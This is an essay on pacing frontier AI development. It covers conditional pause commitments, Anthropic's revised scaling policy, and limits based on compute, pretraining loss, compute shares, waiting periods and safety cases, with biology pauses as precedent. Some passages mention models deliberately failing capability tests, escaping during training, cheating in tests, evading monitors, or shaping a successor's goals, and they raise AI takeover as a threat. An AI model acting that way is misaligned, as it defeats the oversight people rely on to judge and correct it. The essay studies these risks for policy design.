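A conditional commitment has a trigger instead of a starting date. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. It tests its models as it develops them. Work continues unless a model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready. In that case, the company stops work until they are.

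Many people found this attractive in 2023 because they didn't have to agree on how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who thought the danger was decades away could accept the promise, expecting it to require no sacrifice for a long time.

One safety researcher in the 2023 debate proposed pausing when a model could pass 10 of the 12 tasks in a test of autonomous abilities. That would be too late only if a weaker model could already escape during training or deliberately fail the test, a possibility the researcher considered negligible. An opponent answered that an immediate pause had a larger safety margin, and that a test with a proper margin might already have been triggered. They mostly disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. A test can warn of gradual improvement, but a model whose abilities jump might go straight past the threshold.

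#### From 2023 to the Seoul summit

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", which set safeguards for models according to their capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

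The promise became international in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and no one could penalize a company that broke its commitments.

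*Coordinated Pausing* proposed that if one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would also pause related work. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The companies nevertheless adopted separate promises, so a company that kept its word could fall behind one that did not.

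OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested one of these promises. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its safety policy. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm it. The company did halt some of its training, which may have had much the same effect as the promised pause. Outsiders could not tell whether it did so because of the pledge or would have chosen to stop anyway.

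#### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective-action problem as the main reason, since the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

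In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as it hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some safeguards were also more than any single company could provide. A RAND report had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

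The company still promises to delay development in two situations. If it clearly leads in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it can do the same.

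The promise about leading resembles Alexander's surgical pause. The delay can end when a competitor catches up, even if the model has become no safer. The promise about matching competitors requires strong evidence about each of them, which will be hard to get while companies keep so much of their safety work confidential.

#### The critics' reply

The fullest response is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization in Oxford. It points out that the original promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. A 2024 revision widened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Critics complained that Anthropic had let people think the promise was binding.

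They also argued that the public promise had made Anthropic less likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation. A real pause, they said, would have been a much stronger warning to governments than a report concluding that the risk was too high but that going ahead was justified. They warned that other companies might now weaken their own promises. And if the problem is collective action, they argued, Anthropic's reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

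Williams and Freund shared several of these worries but ended up fairly positive about the change. They argued that if a company will not pause, it should say so, because otherwise it has an incentive to deny that its models have reached a threshold. They also welcomed the new policy's regular risk reports, which cover some unreleased models.

Their case for honesty is convincing, but the critics' point about regulation is stronger than Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement. In February, the company said that governments were acting slowly. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation to limit the pace of the whole industry, which is close to what the critics had said his company's argument required.

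Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had described part of the problem in *We're Not Ready* (2023), which warned that badly designed regulation could work like an honor system, in which people who worry about the risks leave AI development and those who worry less race ahead. The promises that companies made separately in 2023 and 2024 had the same flaw.

### Cases that test the distinction

A targeted slowdown restricts only some of the AI projects that a general pause would stop, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones. Most proposals decide by training compute, which sometimes misclassifies a project.

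A medical model can exceed a compute threshold without being a step towards general AI. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, used slightly more than 10^24 operations in training. It cannot hold a conversation or run a company's servers, so a slowdown aimed at general capability should not apply to it. A rule based only on compute would include it if the threshold were 10^24. The usual remedy is to exempt narrow systems, but someone then has to decide what counts as narrow. Protein design also has dangerous uses, which may need their own safety rules but are not a reason to slow general AI.

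A limit on training would not apply to a company that trains nothing new but uses an existing model to write code and run experiments for AI research. That work may produce the next frontier model sooner than extra computing power would, so a targeted slowdown has to cover it. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement evidently agreed, since they wrote about pacing "automated AI development". Amodei likewise wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit has to depend on how people use the model, because the same model might also be helping a hospital fix its booking system.

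The hardest case is a small model trained by a better method. If it can do what a frontier model does, it carries the same risks, and the slowdown should cover it however little computing power it used. PauseAI's proposal would cover any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, but developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

Better methods also make any fixed threshold less effective. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations to reach today would take about 10^24 in just over two years. A government could keep lowering the threshold, which would catch more and more harmless projects, or it could restrict research into better methods.

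### A draft treaty that also limits research

MIRI's researchers chose to do both if necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a prohibition like the one in the superintelligence statement would look like in practice.

A coalition of countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve these runs in writing, at the data center, after checking that the developer used only permitted methods. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. The coalition would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

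Coalition members would also use monitored facilities to house every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so nobody could easily do a banned run on unmonitored chips.

The limit of 10^24 training operations is below the frontier, since training China's DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, and companies could keep selling access to them. The coalition's technical body could also exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests from the limit.

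Besides limiting training, the draft restricts research into better training methods for general AI and into more efficient AI chips. A country could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish research that the coalition prohibits outright. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it by citing the threefold yearly gain and the risk of a sudden one. A single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

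This would be close to a general pause for AI researchers but a targeted halt for most of society. A doctor could use existing AI, and a drug company could develop new AI tools for its own work. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to have little effect outside AI but concede that they must be "somewhat broad" within it. To enforce them, governments might interview researchers and track where they work. The draft gives estimates of about 5,000 technical researchers at the leading companies and about 70,000 attendees at the main AI conferences.

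One assumption behind the draft is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence, so monitoring their use seemed fairly easy. They warned that if models became capable enough, controls on their use would have to be more invasive. In its October 2026 assessment, METR thought AI accounted for most of a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress. A version of the draft written today would therefore probably be more restrictive.

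The halt could last for decades. The suggested conditions for ending it include a safety field with years of successes, an established consensus that its methods work, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists and governments have twice paused a dangerous kind of research without pausing biology.

#### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses.

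Scientists could still do other genetic research, including recombinant work outside these categories, although Berg's group urged caution with animal DNA. The pause was voluntary, but the few researchers who could do the experiments it covered knew one another and appear to have complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They kept a ban on the most dangerous work, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

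#### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

The US government's later pause concerned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which scientists do to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011, two teams had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, renewed the alarm.

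In October 2014, the White House announced that the government would stop funding new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through the air. It asked researchers with existing government funding or private money to pause such work voluntarily. Scientists could still study natural strains and track outbreaks.

Even this narrow rule stopped work that officials wanted to continue. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten resume. Some of those ten had adapted the MERS virus to infect mice so that scientists could test treatments. A compute threshold might similarly restrict a useful medical model.

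The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure in which a panel reviews the risks and benefits of such projects before the government funds them. Officials had agreed on who would decide each case, though they had not established that the experiments were safe. Alexander's regulatory pause would also end with such an agreement.

Both pauses were easier to arrange than one on frontier AI would be. Berg's colleagues had little money at stake. The US government could stop most of the virus research by withholding grants, but private investors pay for most frontier AI. The agreement on virus research did not last. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

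## Ways to limit the pace of frontier AI

A slowdown has to limit something that inspectors can measure, because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous AI model. In 1974, by contrast, biologists could name the experiments they wanted to postpone. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people call for "pacing" without agreeing on how it would work. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one.

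By early December 2026, the debate was mainly about five mechanisms. Companies or governments could limit the computing power used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, the share of a company's computing power spent on making models more capable, or how soon a new model may help build the next one. They could also let a company proceed only if it shows that the risk is low enough.

### Training-compute thresholds

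A compute threshold either bans training runs above a certain number of operations or requires permission for them. Developers can work out the number before they start. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

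Inspectors can compare a company's figure with the number of chips it ran and how long it ran them.

In 2023, compute was a sensible stand-in for capability. Three years earlier, researchers led by Jared Kaplan had found that language models' prediction errors fell smoothly as training compute grew. Companies were improving their models largely by making pretraining runs bigger, and few could afford the biggest ones. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI around the world mostly assumed this would continue. He saw growing evidence that bigger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and that companies were turning to models that use more computing power "reasoning" before they answer. A threshold on training operations does not limit the computing power a model uses to answer.

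Better algorithms have weakened the threshold further. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected AI to speed up the search for better ones.

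Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53, with its threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. According to McCandlish, the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the rules because they relied on that threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

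If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress, and it gives inspectors many more projects to watch. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 11,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed. Performing 10^25 in the same time takes about 1,160, which would cost about $36 million at 2025 prices. Real training runs waste much of the chips' capacity and may need two or three times as many, but a great many companies could still afford that.

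This is a problem for any international agreement that relies on finding large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. Its designers thought that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing power than outsiders assumed, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner. A reply to the post pointed out that McCandlish had spoken of *most* Claude models, so the largest ones may still have used more than 10^26.

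A developer can also stay below a threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by improving an existing model and counting only the new operations. Regulators could also count the operations used to train the existing model, but its training history is hard to reconstruct if someone else built it.

Compute is still useful for deciding which companies to look at, because training a frontier model takes a lot of it. McCandlish calls compute an important basis for AI research, but he wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

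### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss automatically accounts for better algorithms, because it depends on how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much computing power its training used. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit as a shared safety measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. He also published OpenAI's loss figures, which companies normally keep secret, arguing that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the help this gave competitors.

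To measure loss, researchers show a base model text that it has not seen and record the probability p it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss on that token is

−ln p.

If the model gave the right token a 90% chance, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6. The model's pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text. Pachocki prefers the term perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

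Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code, show why he thought this urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. Improvement in the finished models' measured capabilities did not accelerate as much, and researchers have not agreed on why. Caputo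 was therefore right that compute thresholds would weaken, but pretraining has not stalled.

#### Kaplan's objections

Twelve days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and gave three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit.

His main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

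| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions and loss figures are not comparable between companies. But the 22-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is too large for these problems to explain.

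Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat, with almost no downside for themselves, by changing their training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable.

Kaplan's last objection is that if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

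#### How a company could cheat

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of cheating. A model that never uses the letter "z" could be extremely capable, but its average loss would be infinite, because it gives every "z" in the test a probability of zero and −ln 0 is infinite.

An auditor would notice that at once, but a company could be subtler. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a "z", and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a trillion. Each then has a loss of about 27.6, which raises the average loss by nearly 0.03. That is more than OpenAI's models improved in a typical year before 2026, measured in the same units.

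Larsen and his co-authors would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They admit it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to split text into tokens differently, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could change the loss.

Companies could also keep inventing better training methods without using them. If someone stole the methods, or a company used them all at once when the limit was lifted or broken, much of the time gained would be lost. AI researchers call such a store of unused progress an overhang. Most ways of slowing AI create one, but a loss limit creates a large one unless it also restricts research into algorithms.

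Pachocki had named several difficulties himself. Loss is hard to compare between companies, does not show which dangerous things a model can do, and leaves out progress after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach either, though it must be above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same secret set of text. They are more worried about progress after pretraining, because today's base models might already be good enough for a company to build an AI that matches the best human AI researchers without improving pretraining.

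They still concluded that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI. Kaplan's figures support this conclusion. He accepts that a lower loss generally guarantees a minimum level of capability, so the limit would catch some dangerous models, but a model with a high loss is not necessarily weak.

#### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures, since outsiders cannot test unreleased models. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

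A capability score is closer to what people fear than loss is, but a company learns the final score only once the model exists, while it can forecast and measure loss during pretraining. A company could also train its model to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and having other AI systems search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

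### Caps on computing for capability research

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how a company uses its computing power as a whole. This would slow pretraining, reinforcement learning and the search for better algorithms together, because all three need chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a way to do this.

The company first logs every job on its chips, including the hours used, the chip type, who ran the job, and the model and data involved. It then converts the hours into a common unit, since newer chips do more work per hour.

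Next, the company classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, and running AI agents that help with this work. The company also estimates how many of its chips were idle. Finally, it publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

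In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The rest of the freed capacity goes to safety research and to filters that catch misuse. The company could then earn more from its existing models while developing new ones more slowly.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any single detail.

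#### Drawing the line

Larsen and Dean acknowledge that capability research is hard to define exactly. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. They think the exact boundary matters little, as long as a company cannot make large gains in capability with computing power it has labeled for other uses.

The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a way to avoid most of these judgments. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code they had to publish. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models' capabilities would be giving the improvement to its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid working on the company's best models, because publishing the code could reveal how those models work. The project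 therefore suggested starting with a safety share of about 5%, allowing some exceptions to publication, and raising the share once the rules worked.

A company could cheat most easily through its customers. An outside firm could pay to run the company's model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back, and the log would show only a paying customer. The AI Futures Project wants companies to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers do. To enforce this, it would rely on auditors, staff interviews, whistleblower protection and heavy penalties. A company could also stockpile training data before the cap began.

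A percentage cap gets looser as a company grows. If a company's total computing power doubles every year, then in two years 15% of the total will be almost as much as 64% is today. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but it would favor the company with the most efficient algorithms.

Auditing would also require more cooperation than companies have shown so far. Anthropic published its own figures on how it divides its computing power but dropped an outside check of this from METR's autumn assessment.

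#### Whether the computing power should come from research at all

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) questions whether capability research is the right place to cut. In his model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

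If the risk at full speed is 75%, moving computing power early from customers to safety research lowers it to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. New capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more.

This is a serious challenge to the idea that safety requires a slowdown, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. Gan's model assumes that the regulator cannot accept a long delay, so it leaves out that option. It also assumes that extra computing power reliably produces knowledge that makes AI safer. If safety research needs time for people to think and for mistakes to show up, more computing power will not replace that time.

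### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company may finish a new model but must wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei proposed this in his November essay as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that AI companies have used AI models for years for routine research work, such as writing code to filter data, so a ban on all such use would go too far. But he thinks it would be dangerous for a model to build its successor, and for that successor to build another, without human understanding.

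Under his proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1 and has to wait 60 days before its researchers can use it in their work. It could still test the model in March and sell access to it, but its researchers would keep working with the previous model until April 30. Companies now often use a model internally before anyone else sees it. A wait might reverse that order and give the public more time to prepare.

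An auditor needs to know when the company last changed the model's weights and what its staff have used the model for since. The model's use is harder to check, because someone has to decide which conversations and agent runs count as research on new models. The AI Futures Project thinks this is manageable with practice. It would ideally make exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but warns that companies could abuse them.

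The word "significantly" creates another loophole. A company could improve its model in many small steps and claim that none was significant. But if every small update restarted the waiting period, a company that updated its model each week could never use the latest version for research. That might be the intent, but it would make the rule much stricter than it looks.

In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait of nine months. It argued that this would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to oppose a wait, because if they are right, researchers lose little by using an older model.

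### Why Anthropic's six-week delay gained only days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lifland reports that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

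The figure is small because only one training run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments, improve algorithms, prepare data and train existing models further. If the number of operations needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, six weeks of this work would benefit the delayed run as much as having about 13% more computing power.

What Anthropic loses is mainly the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, going without it for 42 days costs about

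42 × 0.06 / 1.06 ≈ 2.4 days

of progress. The 6% is only an illustration, but it shows how a delay of weeks can shrink to days. It also shows when such a delay would matter more. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same six weeks would cost 21 days.

The delay could still be useful. Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment work, and the modelling measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks spent improving security before a model exists could prevent its theft, even if its successors arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

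### The modelled delays compared

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several of these measures.

| Measure | Assumptions | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
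| Wait of 14 days | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Delays one run while other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |

A wait delays the later milestone longer because it applies again to each new generation of models. By the time AI does most of the research, researchers, human or AI, spend the first two or three months of every generation working with an older and slower assistant. The total delay is still less than two full waits because they make some progress in the meantime.

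The estimates for the waits are medians from wide distributions, and the AI Futures Project's Lifland calls both figures for the 60–90-day wait highly uncertain. He also thinks it is generous to assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement. The estimate for the 15% cap is also rough. The measures do not all delay the same milestone, so the table is better for comparing rough sizes than for ranking measures with similar estimates.

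All the estimates come from one group, which assumes in its model that AI will speed up AI research more and more. In August, its members' median forecasts for when AI would fully automate coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. If AI speeds up research much less than the group assumes, a waiting period would delay progress by less than the table suggests. A cap on computing power would still slow research by people, because they also need chips for their experiments.

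Even with these doubts, the gap between a year and a few days is too big to result from the assumptions alone. A cap that reduces most kinds of research for a long time should gain far more time than a short delay to a single activity.

### Progress only with a safety case

The fifth mechanism would limit danger directly, while these four limit proxies for it. A company could go ahead only if its safety case showed that the risk was below a threshold.

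In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described its best guess at the ideal way to regulate the pace of AI. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each frontier company that an employee has. The assessors would estimate the risk from everything each company planned to do in a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. If a company's combined estimate was too high, the company would have to change its plans.

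The main attraction of tying the pace of AI development to safety is that companies could be allowed to move faster if they became safer. For example, they might all agree to use an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, because it would lower everyone's risk. If a company caught its model trying to shape its successor's goals, the sensible response would be to stop using that model, but a rule that only slowed research would not require this.

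The timing would also be better, because a constant cap on computing power provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

The project had already identified weaknesses in this method. It needs competent assessors whom the government listens to, and companies would press those assessors to find the risk acceptable. A government could also punish a company it disliked by having assessors exaggerate the danger. A cap on computing power would be harder to abuse in this way because it applies equally to everyone and leaves less room for opinion. Assessors might also miss harms that happen elsewhere, such as a competitor stealing a company's methods.

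#### The case against using it now

Writing for the same group on November 30, Alek Westover argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that the method is wrong for now. He describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they find its argument unconvincing.

Westover objects that deployment is not the only danger. Thieves could steal a company's discoveries even if it never built a dangerous model. A check on each model might also come too late, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected.

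He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgment, their verdicts would be confusing and controversial, and there would be strong pressure to let companies continue. He expects that dangerous work would go on much as before, but "with a stamp of approval". For the same reason, it would be hard to write an industry standard or a law that said what a safety case must contain.

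The project has changed its advice more than its view of the method. It had already written in August that risk limits needed more preparation than the alternatives and might be hard to carry out competently. Westover's complaint about deployment does not apply to the August design, in which assessors would consider all of a company's work, but his complaint about the missing science does.

#### Amodei's contrary preference

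Amodei favors blocking the training or use of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match. According to Lifland, Amodei considers this more promising than capping computing power for research, but the AI Futures Project disagrees.

Amodei's version covers internal training and use as well as public release, so it avoids part of Westover's first objection. It also lets a careful company work at full speed until its model reaches a threshold, whereas a cap would hold back careful and careless companies equally. This is a good reason to prefer his version for someone who believes, as Amodei does, that companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices.

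But his approach requires someone to judge whether safety has improved enough, and the evidence is weakest on that question. METR's reviewers accepted that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A rule triggered by a high level of capability would take effect just as that reason stopped applying.

For now, Westover has the better argument about what should set the ordinary pace, because auditors can count chip hours much more reliably than they can judge whether a model is hiding its aims. But a cap alone would let a company run a model known to be dangerous as long as it stayed within its share, so a government would also need the power to block that model. Lifland supports that power despite his doubts about risk assessment. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about whether to slow companies down before anyone has found a particular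 model too dangerous.

The effect of a safety-case rule on the pace of AI would depend almost entirely on how strict the assessors were. If they insisted on strong evidence that the yearly risk was below one in a million, no frontier model would pass today, and the rule would halt frontier development until the science improved. If they accepted a plausible argument that the risk was "low", Anthropic's summer models would have passed, and the rule would not have slowed the company.

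## Arguments over whether a targeted slowdown works

A limit that every company obeyed would still be worth little if slower progress did not make AI safer. The case for a targeted slowdown rests on four premises:

1. The gravest risk comes from the most capable models.
2. Regulators can separate work on those models from the rest of AI.
3. People will use the extra time to make AI safer.
4. Most of AI's benefits survive the limit.

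Anyone who wants to slow down before rivals do must also explain why the rivals won't simply take the lead.

### Where the gravest risk comes from

A targeted slowdown rests on the premise that failures of the most capable models can do the most harm, even if those models are not the worst behaved. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in most runs. But a model that knows too little biology to help make a pathogen adds nothing to the risk of an engineered pandemic, however often it cheats, while one that could design a pathogen may be dangerous even if it rarely misbehaves.

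In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argues that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. An AI that wanted to survive would still need people, he says, because robots cannot yet run the world for it. He also thinks a program could not improve itself enough to take over the world within hours, because each new model takes enormous resources to train. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

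The argument about robots applies only to an AI that wants to survive, and Decker thinks the more likely threat is an AI that behaves like a cancer. His point about resources is a good reason to doubt a leap within hours, but a weaker reason to doubt one within months. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Even if he is right about the next three years, he expects any such danger to come from models more capable than today's. He disagrees with supporters of a slowdown about when to start.

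A slowdown does less to reduce the risk from models that already exist. Gan, the economist who modeled how companies might divide their computing power, distinguishes the risk that comes with each advance in capability, however fast or slowly it happens, from the risk that builds up every month a dangerous model is in use. Slower progress doesn't change the first risk, but it increases the second by adding months of use at each level of capability. A slowdown alone therefore raises the total risk slightly, and it helps only if people use the time to improve safety.

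### Whether the limit can stay narrow

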